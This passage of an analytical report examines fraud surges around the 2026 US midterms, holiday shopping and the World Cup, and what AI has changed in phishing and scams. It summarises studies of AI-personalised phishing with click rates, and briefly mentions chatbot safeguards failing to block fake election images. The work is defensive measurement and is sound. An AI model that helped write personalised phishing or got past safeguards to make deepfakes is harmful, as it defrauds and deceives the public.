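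In October, researchers at the security company Attaxion traced 30 unofficial Texas campaign shops to two sellers, who supplied supporters of both parties (Knutsson (2026), in *Is that campaign merch store official?*). One shop kept accepting donations after the candidate's official ActBlue page had closed. Another, whose address differed from that of Texas politician Ken Paxton's older site only in its ending, sold products both supporting and attacking him. WhoisXML API had already tied dozens of suspicious sites to two email addresses, so the two companies may have found some of the same people, and adding their totals could count the same shops twice.

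It is not clear whether these shops defrauded anyone. A seller who ships the shirt but has no link to the candidate has misled the buyer, but it is more serious if the shirt never arrives or the seller keeps the donation. As with the face-mask shops of 2020, nobody reported placing a test order. Alexandre François, the WhoisXML API researcher behind the study, told Fox News that it had found no direct evidence that donors lost money. Only the payment platforms could see such losses, and the study did not include their data.

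The sums may also be small. One of the shops drew roughly 1,500 visits in June, according to third-party estimates. If one visitor in 50 spent $40 (invented figures, for illustration), the shop would have taken in $1,200 that month. A hundred such shops would have taken in $120,000, about 0.01% of the fraud losses that Americans report to the FTC in an average month. Visits were rising and had probably not peaked by June, but even ten times that total would be too little to notice in national figures.

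François said that AI makes such sites quicker to build. That is likely, but several of the Georgia shops had nearly identical layouts and stock, which a seller can produce without AI by copying a template. This kind of business also predates the 2026 AI tools. In 2024, the news site 404 Media found that a clothing company in Guangzhou, China, was behind Facebook ads that promised donations to political committees backing Harris or Trump. The company was either making illegal foreign donations or, if it kept the money, cheating its customers.

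### How the warnings grew in the retelling

By the autumn, others had restated several of these cautious counts as firm claims. TechRadar (2026) called more than 5,000 election domains "malicious" in a headline and said they had appeared since January. That number matches the sum of Check Point's two counts, which covered only the month to mid-May, and Check Point had not called the domains malicious. AARP cited the same report for its statement that many of the "vote" domains "are used for scams".

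The Atlanta Journal-Constitution wrote that about a fifth of the domains in WhoisXML API's study appeared fraudulent, which is probably a misreading. Of the study's 62,081 domains, 13,645 (22%) have names that read like campaign sites, and the study's researcher said that many of those could be legitimate. A fifth of the total would be about 12,400 fraudulent sites, compared with 12 confirmed look-alike shops and a few dozen suspected ones.

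The FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026), published on 15 October, said that scammers "could exploit" the midterms. It also said that scammers use AI to imitate candidates' voices, but it described no cases and gave no figures. The next day, the headline of Markovic (2026), *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, presented the voice cloning as already happening in the midterms.

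A forecaster who later used press coverage to check whether the warnings came true would be relying on circular evidence, because nearly all of the many articles describing a surge were based on the warnings. Publicity can also raise the number of reports, as it did in Australia in 2007. Election warnings carry a further risk that tax-season warnings don't. Kathy Boockvar, formerly Pennsylvania's chief election official, told Landers that Check Point's report could fuel voters' fears, although she considered the growth in websites a significant concern.

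### The warnings against the outcome

| Warning | Notice before the vote | What it warned of | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | Five months | "Elevated" phishing, impersonation and AI-made deception | Several dated phishing cases, without totals |
| WhoisXML API, in Fox News | Three months | Shops and donation pages in candidates' names | Dozens of unofficial shops, without confirmed losses |
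| FBI | 19 days | Fake investment pools, political committees, shops and voter-registration pages | Registration phishing earlier in the year, without counts |

The phishing cases are real but thinly documented. In April, the Federal Voting Assistance Program, which helps Americans overseas vote, warned of fraudulent newsletters in its name. Rhode Island's election division warned in July about an email asking people to click a link to verify their registration. In September, voters from Pennsylvania to Virginia received texts demanding they verify their "voter profile".

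Michael Bruemmer, a fraud specialist at the credit-reporting company Experian, told AARP that the Rhode Island email and the September texts were both attempts to install malware. AARP doesn't provide a technical analysis of the links or say how many people received the messages. Genuine campaign texts can be just as pushy, which makes them easier to imitate and the fake ones harder to count. "Scam PACs", political action committees that raise money for a cause and spend it on themselves, are also hard to count. The FBI notes that some may be properly registered, so a fraudulent PAC can look like one that is merely wasteful.

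The record of AI-enabled fraud is even thinner. There is good evidence that campaigns used AI to imitate opponents and that chatbot safeguards did not always stop people from making fake election images (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). But none of these accounts describes a named donor who paid an AI imitation of a midterm candidate. The first post-election assessments cover other topics. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome 2026), for example, discusses how officials use AI and how accurately chatbots answer voters' questions.

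Check Point's forecast would be hard to mark right or wrong even with perfect data, because "elevated" is too vague. A version that a payment company could have settled by Christmas might have read: "In October 2026, cardholders will dispute at least twice as many payments to campaign-themed shops as in October 2025, with 70% probability."

The lack of published losses by early December is weak evidence that losses were small. Someone who ordered a shirt in late October might wait a month before complaining, and donors may never find out they were cheated. People who entered their details on a fake registration page may not realize it was fake until a thief opens an account in their name. The FBI's annual totals for 2026 will not appear until 2027, and its recent reports have no category for election fraud. State attorneys general and local prosecutors may also have cases that have drawn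 little attention.

Weaker cooperation between agencies may be another reason the midterms have no published fraud count. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported that the federal government was working less closely with states and industry before the midterms. Nextgov's *Hackers are already laying groundwork to disrupt the 2026 midterms, research says* (2026) reported that the administration had also proposed ending the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's election-security programme. However, cooperation was closer in 2024, and that election has no published fraud count either, so weaker cooperation can't be the main explanation.

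### No baseline from 2022 or 2024

Forecasters had no fraud count from an earlier election to use as a baseline for 2026. The FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2024 US General Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2024), published on 29 October, a week before the vote, described the same four schemes as the 2026 notice and, like that notice, gave no counts. It did not mention AI, although the New Hampshire robocall had taken place nine months earlier.

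The repetition is still useful, because anyone who read the 2024 notice could have predicted the main lures of 2026, and an agency could have prepared its advice then. Nineteen days' notice was better than seven, but a warning before the spring primaries would have reached people sooner. The FBI says that these schemes had already exploited state and local elections, donors give throughout the campaign, and the Rhode Island alert came three months before the FBI's.

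The best figures from earlier elections don't measure a surge in fraud. In the three months before the 2022 midterms, Cloudflare, an internet-security company, processed more than 20 million emails for campaigns, election officials and related organisations, and blocked about 150,000 phishing attempts, less than 1% of the total. Hess gives no figure for an ordinary three months to compare this with. The messages were also aimed at campaign staff, whose passwords might interest spies as well as thieves.

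Google's figures from Project Shield, a service that protects websites from denial-of-service attacks, do allow a comparison over time. These attacks flood a site with traffic until it stops working. Weekly attacks rose fourfold in the second half of 2022. Attacks on candidates' sites dropped quickly after Election Day, while attacks on election-information sites continued until mid-December. These attacks don't take people's savings, so the fourfold rise can't be used as a fraud surge ratio. But Google could measure the rise because it monitored the same kinds of sites before, during and after the election.

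Payment companies could also look for donation fraud by counting disputed payments to campaign-themed shops each week from September to December 2026 and comparing them with the same weeks of 2025, when there was no national election. Disputes arrive late, so the companies would have to date each one by the original payment. A company with customers in several countries could also compare countries that vote in different months. If disputes rose before each country's election and stayed flat elsewhere, the election would be a much more convincing explanation than Christmas shopping or a general growth in fraud.

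## Holiday shopping and the 2026 World Cup

Black Friday and Christmas come every year, so a bank preparing for holiday fraud can start from what happened the year before. The men's football World Cup comes every four years, usually in a different country. Before the 2026 tournament, which ran from 11 June to 19 July in the United States, Canada and Mexico, forecasters had to rely on evidence from Qatar 2022 or smaller competitions. Holiday shopping and the World Cup both involve huge numbers of card payments, so payment companies can separate a rise in fraud from a rise in spending, though most published figures don't separate the two.

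### Annual totals for a seasonal problem

In late November 2026, the FBI's Jacksonville office warned holiday shoppers that non-payment and non-delivery scams had cost Americans more than $503 million the year before, according to Newsroom America's *FBI Jacksonville Warns Holiday Shoppers as Scams Cost $503 Million Nationwide* (2026). That total covers the whole year and includes losses by sellers who shipped goods and were never paid. The office gave a seasonal figure only for its own part of Florida, where victims lost more than $2.5 million during the last shopping season. It gave no figure for the rest of the year, so it is unclear whether losses there were higher during the holidays.

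The national total also fell unexpectedly in 2025. In its 2025 holiday advisory, the U.S. Treasury (2025) put losses in the same FBI category at $785 million for 2024, so reported losses fell by 36% in a year when the FBI's total for all internet crime rose by 26%. A forecast that 2025 would repeat 2024 would have been 56% too high. Shoppers may actually have lost less, but the FBI added at least one category, charity fraud, to its 2025 report, and other changes may have moved some complaints to different categories.

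Annual totals can't show whether fraud peaks in December, and the indirect evidence conflicts. The financial company in *Scam Pandemic* usually saw phishing rise with holiday shopping. Hoxhunt found almost no holiday increase in workplace phishing, and ScamVerify says complaints to the FTC peak in March. All three could be right, because people mostly shop from personal accounts, and a buyer whose present never arrives may not complain until well into the new year.

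Action Fraud's monthly reports would be a better source. Johnson and Nikolovska used them to study the pandemic, but they adjusted for the Christmas season instead of measuring its effect.

Adeniya's (2025) master's thesis, *Exploratory Analysis of Cyberattack Patterns on E-commerce Platforms Using Statistical Methods*, tested for a holiday effect in data breaches and found that attacks during holiday shopping events were significantly more severe than others (p = 0.0121). The thesis scored severity partly by looking for alarming words in each incident's summary. With thousands of incidents, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and a breach at a retailer may not cost any shopper money.

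Surveys and security companies give larger numbers. The Massachusetts Office of Consumer Affairs and Business Regulation's *'Tis the Season* (2025) cites $434.4 million in online shopping fraud reported to the FTC in 2024, and says about one in three Americans say they have experienced an online shopping scam. These figures measure different things, since survey respondents may recall scams from years ago while the FTC counts one year's reports. Dividing the reported loss among a third of adults, or more than 80 million people, would give about $5 each.

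Secondhand accounts can make survey answers look like counts of filed claims. Citing an AARP survey, FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that 39% of consumers "filed fraud claims" after buying something from a social media advertisement. That would be about a hundred million claims, but the FBI received about a million complaints of all kinds in 2025. The respondents more likely said they had a bad experience.

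myITforum's *Holiday Scams Are Already in Your Employees’ Inboxes* (2026) reports that phishing with a Black Friday theme is up more than thirteen-fold, and attributes this only to "recent data". Few fraudsters mention Black Friday in June, so, as with a named storm, a large multiple is almost guaranteed.

### Fraud per purchase

Total fraud can rise because people buy more or because a larger share of purchases is fraudulent. For any event, the surge ratio for total fraud equals the ratio for purchases times the ratio for the fraud rate. If purchases double, total fraud doubles even when each purchase is no more likely to be fraudulent than before.

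Over the long weekend from Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2025, the payments company ACI Worldwide found that purchases at its merchants rose by 27% from the year before and that chargebacks came to 0.04% of transactions, SpaceDaily reported. A chargeback is a payment that a bank reverses after the cardholder disputes it. At that rate, 10 million purchases produce 4,000 chargebacks. If purchases grow by 27% and the rate stays the same, there will be 5,080, so a forecast that repeated last year's count would be too low even if shopping was no riskier.

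The 0.04% chargeback rate doesn't show whether holiday purchases are riskier than others, because ACI gave no matching rate for an ordinary weekend. It also counts only successful disputes, so it leaves out fraud that ACI's system stopped. The system refused 2% of purchases, 50 times as many as ended in a chargeback, and these included both fraud and honest customers. The rate probably also misses shoppers who paid fake shops, since a fake shop is unlikely to be an ACI customer.

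ACI also expected a 25% increase in "friendly fraud," in which a customer disputes a genuine purchase, according to its *Friendly Fraud Expected to Increase by 25% Between Thanksgiving and Cyber Monday*. The shop is the victim, so the fraud requires no lure. If the 25% is also a year-on-year figure, friendly fraud would have grown slightly more slowly than purchases, and its rate would have fallen.

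### The Treasury's advisory and AI-made shops

The Treasury's cybersecurity office issues a holiday advisory every year. *Treasury Warns of Holiday Scams as AI Fraud Losses Top $893 Million* (Stone, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition came out on 18 November and named phishing, fake online sales, gift card fraud and fake charities as the most common holiday scams. The advisory's statistics cover whole years and every kind of fraud, including the AI-related losses in Stone's title, so they can't show how much fraud the holidays add or how much holiday fraud uses AI.

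The office's schedule has varied. The table's 2022 and 2023 dates are those of U.S. Treasury's *Treasury's Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection Issues Consumer Advisory* (2022) and a 2023 release with almost the same name. The 2024 date is the date of a report by ABA Banking Journal (2024), and the 2025 date comes from FDD.

| Year | Treasury advisory | Black Friday | Gap |
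|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 December | 25 November | 17 days after |
| 2023 | 22 November | 24 November | 2 days before |
| 2024 | Reported 13 December | 29 November | About 14 days after |
| 2025 | 15 December | 28 November | 17 days after |
| 2026 | 18 November | 27 November | 9 days before |

In three of the five years, the Treasury issued its advisory too late for Black Friday shoppers. The advisory's timing doesn't indicate when fraud begins, so forecasters shouldn't use it as a signal.

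In 2023, the Treasury said that criminals were using AI to automate phishing. In 2026, the Treasury and the FBI's Jacksonville office used the term "super intelligence" for the AI tools that criminals already use. The Jacksonville office said criminals could now imitate retailers and delivery services with "incredible accuracy". The Secret Service and the FTC warned that fraudsters buy search advertisements to place fake shops beside real ones (Marsden, 2026, *US Secret Service Issues Cyber Warning for Black Friday*). No agency appears to have counted the fake shops made with AI.

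### World Cup domains, ten months early

Companies that sell fraud protection began predicting World Cup fraud at least 16 months before the first match. In February 2025, Biometric Update (2025) carried a warning of an "inevitable increase in fraud attempts", a prediction that would have been hard to prove wrong.

The first large group of themed domains appeared that August. Check Point found more than 4,300 in under two months, and Nairametrics' *Fraudsters register 4,300 FIFA World Cup 2026 domains to scam fans* (2025) described all of them as fake. Registrations peaked between 8 and 12 August, according to IT Edge News. That was ten months before the opening match but only seven weeks before selected fans could start buying tickets on 1 October, which is the more relevant date for ticket fraud.

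Registrations continued to follow the calendar of FIFA, football's world governing body. CSC, which manages web addresses for large companies, counted 65,590 new domains containing "FIFA" between January 2022 and 21 April 2026, or about 42 a day. CircleID (2026) reported that the daily count peaked at 1,412 on 31 March 2026, when FIFA confirmed the last teams. SiliconANGLE's *CSC report finds FIFA-themed domain registrations surging* (2026) notes that FIFA registered none of them. But some could belong to fan clubs, bars or speculators rather than fraudsters, and speculators in particular would react to the same news.

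Other companies' counts for 2026 are hard to reconcile.

| Source | What it counted | Domains | Malicious or suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | "FIFA" or "World Cup", April | 9,741 | 1 in 65, with many not yet classified |
| Fortinet | World Cup themes, January to May | Over 13,000 | Nearly 9% |
| Intel 471 | "fifa", since January | About 19,000 | – |

The figures come from Check Point's *Before the First Whistle* (2026), Context.ph's *Cyber threats surge ahead of FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals create 19,000 FIFA-themed domains ahead of 2026 World Cup* (2026). Check Point's share is about 150 domains and Fortinet's is nearly 1,200. Some of the difference probably comes from timing, since Check Point judged domains only days or weeks old. Others, including ACI in the press release with its tournament data, have since described all 9,741 domains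 as fraudulent.

The FBI's *Threat Actors Spoofing FIFA Websites in Advance of the 2026 World Cup* (2026), published on 27 May, 15 days before the first match, lists 36 web addresses that imitate FIFA's site. Six of the names refer to jobs or hiring and only four to tickets, so a bank that prepared only for ticket fraud would have overlooked a common lure. A search of new registrations for "fifa" or "worldcup" would have missed at least five of the 36, because the name misspells or abbreviates those words or the page sits under someone else's domain. The true share missed could be higher, since the FBI may have found many of its examples by searching for the same words.

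### Borrowing from earlier tournaments

ACI Worldwide's *FIFA World Cup* (2026) is more useful than the domain counts because it measures fraud as a share of spending, which a rise in ticket sales alone would not increase. It covers 24.5 million transactions at 61 merchants that sell to fans of live events. Before the 2024 Copa América, the South American championship, which the United States hosted, attempted fraud on online and phone card payments reached 4% of transaction value. That was 3.6 times the 2023 average, which implies an average of about 1.1%.

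The press release's title attributes the surge to "past World Cups", but the multiple comes from the Copa América. The 4% is also not comparable with the 0.04% for Black Friday, because it measures attempts by value, while the Black Friday figure measures completed disputes by number. Fraudulent orders before the Copa América were about 1.5 times as large as honest ones, which makes fraud's share higher by value than by number.

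It also doesn't measure the fraud that most of the warnings described. ACI sees criminals using stolen cards at genuine ticket sellers, but a fan's payment to a fake ticket site normally wouldn't pass through ACI's merchants.

A few days before the 2026 final, Vorniceanu (2026) summarised figures from the fraud-prevention company Riskified on the World Cup in Qatar. Fraud there rose throughout the tournament instead of following sales, and ended 336% above its pre-tournament level. Same-day ticket purchases were nearly six times riskier than advance ones. ACI, by contrast, says the clearest warning comes in the days and weeks before the first match. A ticket seller who relied on ACI's figures would have scheduled the most fraud staff for early June, while one who relied on Riskified's would have chosen July. The companies have different customers, so each may be right about its own.

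ACI also treats a rise in foreign cards' share of spending as an early warning. That share rose from an average of 7.5% to 11.5% before the Copa América, and it had reached 10.8% by May 2026. But foreign fans naturally buy tickets to an international tournament, and ACI found that the rate of attempted fraud was more than twice as high on domestic cards (3.2%) as on foreign cards (1.4%). The rise probably shows only that an event is near, and the dates of these events are already public.

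The 2026 tournament also had 104 matches, up from 64, and FIFA let ticket prices move with demand for the first time. A top seat at the final cost $32,970, compared with an inflation-adjusted average of about $1,300 between 1994 and 2022. Higher prices give fans more reason to look for a bargain on unofficial sites. Check Point's count for April was more than five times the Qatar peak, so a forecaster who had used that peak would have made a much larger error than one who used last year's holiday losses.

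Forecasters could carry over the kinds of fraud from earlier events more easily than the numbers. In an analysis quoted by ASIS International (2026), the security company Malwarebytes associates the 2018 World Cup with fake ticket marketplaces, 2022 with phishing about Qatar's Hayya entry permit, and 2026 with cryptocurrency "meme coins" and fake visa services. The University of Georgia's *World Cup Scams Are Getting Harder to Spot* quotes a researcher at the security company TrendAI, who recalled fake ticket pages and a malicious app promising live broadcasts from Qatar, and concludes that the technology has changed more than the scams. The two accounts are compatible. Visitors need permission to enter any host country, so a forecaster could have predicted fraud about entry documents in 2026 without knowing what the fake websites would look like.

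### What happened during the tournament

The most specific evidence of victims comes from Lloyds Bank in Britain, which found a 36% increase in fake-ticket scams linked to the tournament and an average loss of nearly $300, according to The Paypers. If the comparison is with an ordinary period, the surge ratio is about 1.4, far below the multiples for domains and attempted card fraud. But Lloyds customers were far from the stadiums, and the ratio may have been higher in the host countries. In Mexico, a civic organisation estimated that each victim lost between 1,000 and 100,000 pesos (about $55 to $5,500), a range too wide to give a total even if the number of victims were known.

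Before the tournament, The Knoble, an anti-trafficking group, and Feedzai, a fraud-prevention company, said that financial institutions had seen scam incidents rise by "up to 80%" around ticket releases for major events. That is the highest increase any institution reported, so the typical increase was smaller.

Deccan Chronicle's *One Tech Tip* (2026) reported that by 21 June the authorities were warning about fake tickets, phishing sites and illegal streams. Meta and Visa had also disrupted a network that used World Cup branding to send people to fraudulent gambling sites. Nobody appears to have published a count of victims of visa, travel or streaming fraud, so the only evidence that those predictions came true is individual examples.

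*World Cup Fan Buys Tickets That Didn't Exist* (Zidar, 2026) describes buyers on resale markets who never received a usable ticket. Some of these cases involved no clear fraud. A reseller may list a ticket they hope to buy later and then fail to get one. The buyer's complaint would look much like one about a fake ticket, so even a complete count of disputes would mix the two.

Genuine fans' bookings also resembled fraudsters' bookings. Ynetnews' *World Cup travel boom gives fraudsters room to hide* reported Riskified's finding that a fraudster is 80% more likely than an honest customer to buy a last-minute flight. But during a World Cup, supporters book at short notice whenever their team reaches the next round. The share of last-minute bookings that are fraudulent could therefore fall as their number rises, and a rule for flagging them that worked in May would refuse more honest customers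 in July.

Vorniceanu expected the full cost to emerge only after the final, as cardholders disputed payments. Most of those disputes should have arrived by December, but neither FIFA nor the host countries' police appear to have published a total. ACI made one testable prediction, that fraudulent orders could again average close to $400, which it could check against its own records.

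## What AI has changed in fraud so far

Agencies and security companies have warned about AI in every recent surge, but they have rarely measured how much criminals used it. The available figures come from FBI complaints, attempts to detect AI in emails, and experiments on how people respond to AI-written messages. They show that criminals use AI widely to write emails and that it can make phishing more effective, but they provide much less evidence about whether AI has changed fraud around events.

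### What the FBI's $893 million includes

The FBI first published losses from AI-related scams in its report for 2025, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted. People reported losing $893 million to these scams in 22,364 complaints, which made up 4.3% of all losses and 2.2% of all complaints reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center that year.

The FBI classes a complaint as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence at all, without requiring proof that the fraudster used AI or that it made the fraud more convincing. The complaint's entire loss counts toward the AI-related total, even if the fraudster used AI only to make a profile picture.

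Counts of complaints that mention AI probably understate its use in most kinds of fraud, because victims can mention AI only if they notice it. The FBI acknowledges this problem for investment fraud, where complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses. People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.7% for those aged 17 and under. Older people may encounter less AI-enabled fraud, but they may also be less likely to recognise it.

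The count could also be too high. Someone who lost savings to a fake "AI trading" scheme would presumably be counted, even if the fraudster used no AI. The total also includes complaints that are not about fraud, such as 763 about harassment or stalking. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime adds up to only 13,496 complaints, and the bureau does not explain what the other 40% concerned.

| Type of crime, 2025 | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of that type's complaints | Losses in those complaints | Share of that type's losses |
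|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Non-payment and non-delivery | 609 | 1.1% | $3.7 million | 0.7% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

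Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Complaints about fake tax officials fall under government impersonation, and those about Christmas presents that never arrive fall under non-delivery. About 1% of complaints in each category mentioned AI, so it was either rare in these frauds or rarely noticed. The FBI did not use the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so we can't tell whether AI's share was rising, and we can't detect a peak around an event from annual figures.

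AI-related complaints involved an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This difference is weak evidence that AI makes fraud more costly, because investment fraud explains most of it. Without investment fraud, the average is about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

### How much phishing AI writes

Detection software can identify AI-written messages even when recipients don't suspect AI. For *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the email-security company Barracuda worked with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago to analyse spam and malicious emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025. They trained detectors on the assumption that people had written the emails sent before a cut-off date. They estimated that by April 2025 AI was generating at least 51% of spam and about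 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment.

They based these estimates on their most precise detector, which rarely flags human writing but may miss some AI writing, so the real shares could be higher. However, emails may have changed after the cut-off date for reasons unrelated to AI, such as new products to advertise or better translation software, and a detector could wrongly flag those changes as AI writing.

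In the FBI's data, only 0.5% of complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI. If AI wrote about 14% of such emails, most victims who received one did not notice that AI wrote it. The comparison is rough, since Barracuda's sample includes emails that fooled nobody.

AI seems to have changed the wording of fraudulent emails more than the fraud itself. According to Columbia Engineering, attackers mainly used AI to fix typos and grammatical errors, and did not change their strategies. They also used it to produce several versions of the same message, which could make the copies harder for filters to recognise.

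*Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026), from the security-training company Hoxhunt, found much less AI in the phishing that reached its customers' inboxes. The share was under 5% in each of the first 11 months of 2025, then rose from 4% in November to 56% in December and was 40% in January 2026.

Baker and Cartier looked for signs of AI in each email and the page it linked to, including neat labels in the hidden code, coloured boxes, emojis and polished grammar. A human designer can produce all of these, and a criminal can delete the labels, so the method can overcount or undercount AI use. It also can't distinguish a thousand criminals who each use AI from a thousand who bought the same phishing kit from one designer who used AI. The jump was sudden and many of the emails shared the same layout, so a few popular templates may have caused much of it.

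For April 2025, Barracuda estimated that AI wrote half of all spam, while Hoxhunt estimated that it wrote less than a twentieth of the reported phishing emails that had got past a filter. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. A forecast of "the AI share of phishing" therefore has to specify which emails it covers and which detector is used to identify AI-written ones.

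*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 papers on phishing text written by large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), cites an industry estimate that 82.6% of phishing emails show signs of AI. It also gives $10.3 million as the reported losses from phishing that involved such models in 2025. That figure matches the FBI's total for phishing complaints that mention AI in any way, so it does not measure losses to AI-written phishing.

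### Trials with real recipients

If AI makes a message more convincing, the same number of messages could produce more victims. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran the first large trial of AI-personalised phishing, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They emailed about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. For the personalised emails, software searched the web for the recipient's address, and AI models then summarised the results and wrote a message. Each of these emails cost about $0.03.

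On average, 10.0% of people who received a personalised AI email clicked on the link, compared with 3.9% for generic phishing emails and 24.2% for emails the researchers personalised by hand.

Generic emails did about equally badly whether a person or an AI had written them, which is the most important result for event-themed fraud. The improvement came from the personal details, which AI made easy to add. A mass email about a flood or a tax refund usually gives every recipient the same story, so AI might not make it much more effective. Adding personal details also requires finding information about the recipient, and only 3,310 of the recipients had public information online.

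*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) describes a much smaller trial, with 101 participants, that found a much larger effect. The trial used a tool that collected online information about each participant and wrote an email based on it.

| Trial | Participants | Ordinary phishing | Personalised by AI | Written by human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* | 101 | 12% | 54%, or 56% with human help | 54% |
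| Czybik and colleagues | About 7,700 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

If the smaller trial divided its participants evenly among the four kinds of email, each group had about 25 people, and the 54% could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The trial therefore can't show that AI equals human experts, and the larger one suggests that it did not. Both trials counted clicks, so neither shows how many people would have entered a password or sent money.

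People may already be citing the smaller trial's figures as if they described real crime. Chen and colleagues cite an industry report in which "AI-enabled" phishing operations achieve click rates of up to 54%, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. Those numbers probably come from the trial's 101 participants.

Earlier trials with generic AI-written emails reached more people. Czybik and colleagues cite two. In one, with 36,699 recipients, more than 30% of recipients at some smaller companies clicked. In the other, with 9,129 recipients, AI-written emails did as well as human-written ones. These results fit the finding that AI can match people at generic phishing without outperforming them.

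*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, May 2026) examined how convincing personalised AI emails look, without sending any to their targets. Five AI models wrote 17,916 emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. The study compared these with 3,937 real targeted phishing emails from the APWG, and a panel of three AI models judged each email on a set of yes-or-no criteria.

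The AI panel judged 75% to 92% of the AI-written emails to be personalised, depending on the model that wrote them, compared with 8.6% of the real ones. It found the sender credible in 57% to 88% of the AI-written emails and 15.4% of the real ones, and the language natural in almost all of the AI-written emails and 51% of the real ones. Using AI to judge AI-written emails is a weakness, but the panel agreed with human reviewers on 97.75% of the labels for a sample of 150 emails.

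Seventy people then rated some of the emails for suspiciousness on a five-point scale. The real phishing emails averaged 4.44 and the AI emails 2.75, slightly less suspicious than genuine business emails, which averaged 3.11.

The design of the comparison favours AI, however. The APWG's emails come from reports, so somebody had recognised each one as suspicious, and the most convincing phishing may never have been reported. The participants also saw screenshots of emails meant for someone else, so they could not notice wrong details about themselves. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues rightly say that the ratings measure plausibility, not success. But the models they used, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, are old, and current ones would probably do better.

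The evidence on cloned voices is much weaker. No trial as large as the university one appears to have tested them on people who weren't expecting a call. Only three of the 56 papers in Chen and colleagues' review concern voice phishing, and the review covers the words of a call, not the sound of the voice. The number of people who received the 2024 New Hampshire robocall doesn't show how many believed it.

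In its AI section, the FBI puts 2025 losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million. Even if all of those callers used cloned voices, these losses would be about 0.6% of the AI-related total. A bank could get better evidence on voice cloning by calling its own staff, as the university emailed its own members. Half the staff could hear a clone of their manager's voice and half an unfamiliar voice, with both making the same request.

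### Scams that start a conversation

Many frauds now begin with a message that contains no link. Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected 175,430 scams that people posted as screenshots to four Reddit forums between June 2020 and December 2025. They extracted the text with software and grouped the scams by what the first message asked for. Link-based scams, such as fake parcel notices, need the recipient to click, while reply-based scams, such as romantic approaches, job offers and texts supposedly sent to a wrong number, need only an answer.

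Reply-based scams grew by 99.98% a year and link-based scams by 57.29%. By the end, the collection contained about equal numbers of each.

Both growth rates probably overstate the increase in scams people received. The data for 2020 cover only seven months, which makes later years look larger. More than half of the collection (98,584 scams) dates from 2025, and Lu and Butler acknowledge that people may simply have posted more.

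The difference between the rates also depends heavily on romance scams, and without them there would be little sign of a shift towards conversation. Romance scams grew by 168% a year, from 275 in 2020 to more than 39,000 at their highest. Job scams grew by 52% a year and wrong-number scams by 70%, while fake account and payment notices, which are link-based, grew by 61%.

The choice of forums may have exaggerated the shift. Two of the four, r/scambait and r/scambaiting, are for people who deliberately keep scammers talking. If those forums became more popular, the number of posted conversations would rise even if scammers sent the same messages as before.

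AI is a plausible cause of the rise in reply-based scams because these scams depend on conversation, which takes time, and a chatbot can hold many conversations at once. Lu and Butler note that such scams rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT became widely available, but they could not tell which messages AI had written. Criminal groups also run large scam centres, often with forced labour, which would produce more conversations without any AI. The timing fits only loosely, because the sharpest increase in romance scams came in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

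There is also some evidence that scammers did not need AI. Texts about undeliverable parcels first appeared in the collection in June 2023, when anyone could have used a chatbot to vary the wording, but the messages were almost identical, with a similarity score of 96%.

Lu and Butler separated the scammers' messages from the victims' replies, so researchers could test the AI explanation directly. They could run an AI detector on scammers' messages from before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the share flagged as AI-written rose fastest in the categories that grew fastest, the explanation would be much stronger.

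### How AI might change a surge

AI should shorten the delay between an event and the fraud that exploits it, because it speeds up writing messages and building sites. Lallie and colleagues matched relief scams to British government announcements made in 2020, and those scams appeared 2 to 52 days after the announcements. Repeating the analysis for recent payments could show whether the typical delay has shortened, but nobody appears to have made this comparison for any kind of event.

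AI may save fraudsters only a few hours, because rewording an existing phishing site was never slow, and people were registering domains about Hurricane Florence before it reached land in 2018. Fire-themed domains appeared within hours of the Los Angeles evacuation alerts in January 2025, but there is no comparable measurement from a large fire before generative AI.

Cheap translation should also let fraudsters exploit more events, in more languages, at the same time. An email provider could test this by counting the events and languages in the phishing it blocks each month and checking whether the variety has grown faster than the volume since 2022. The Reddit data are no use for this, because Lu and Butler kept only English messages. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 papers, found that research had largely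 neglected AI-driven tactics and that the available datasets were often too small and covered too short a period. Fraudsters were already reusing material across borders before generative AI, as in Lloyd's 2020 examples of nearly identical relief-payment pages for different countries.

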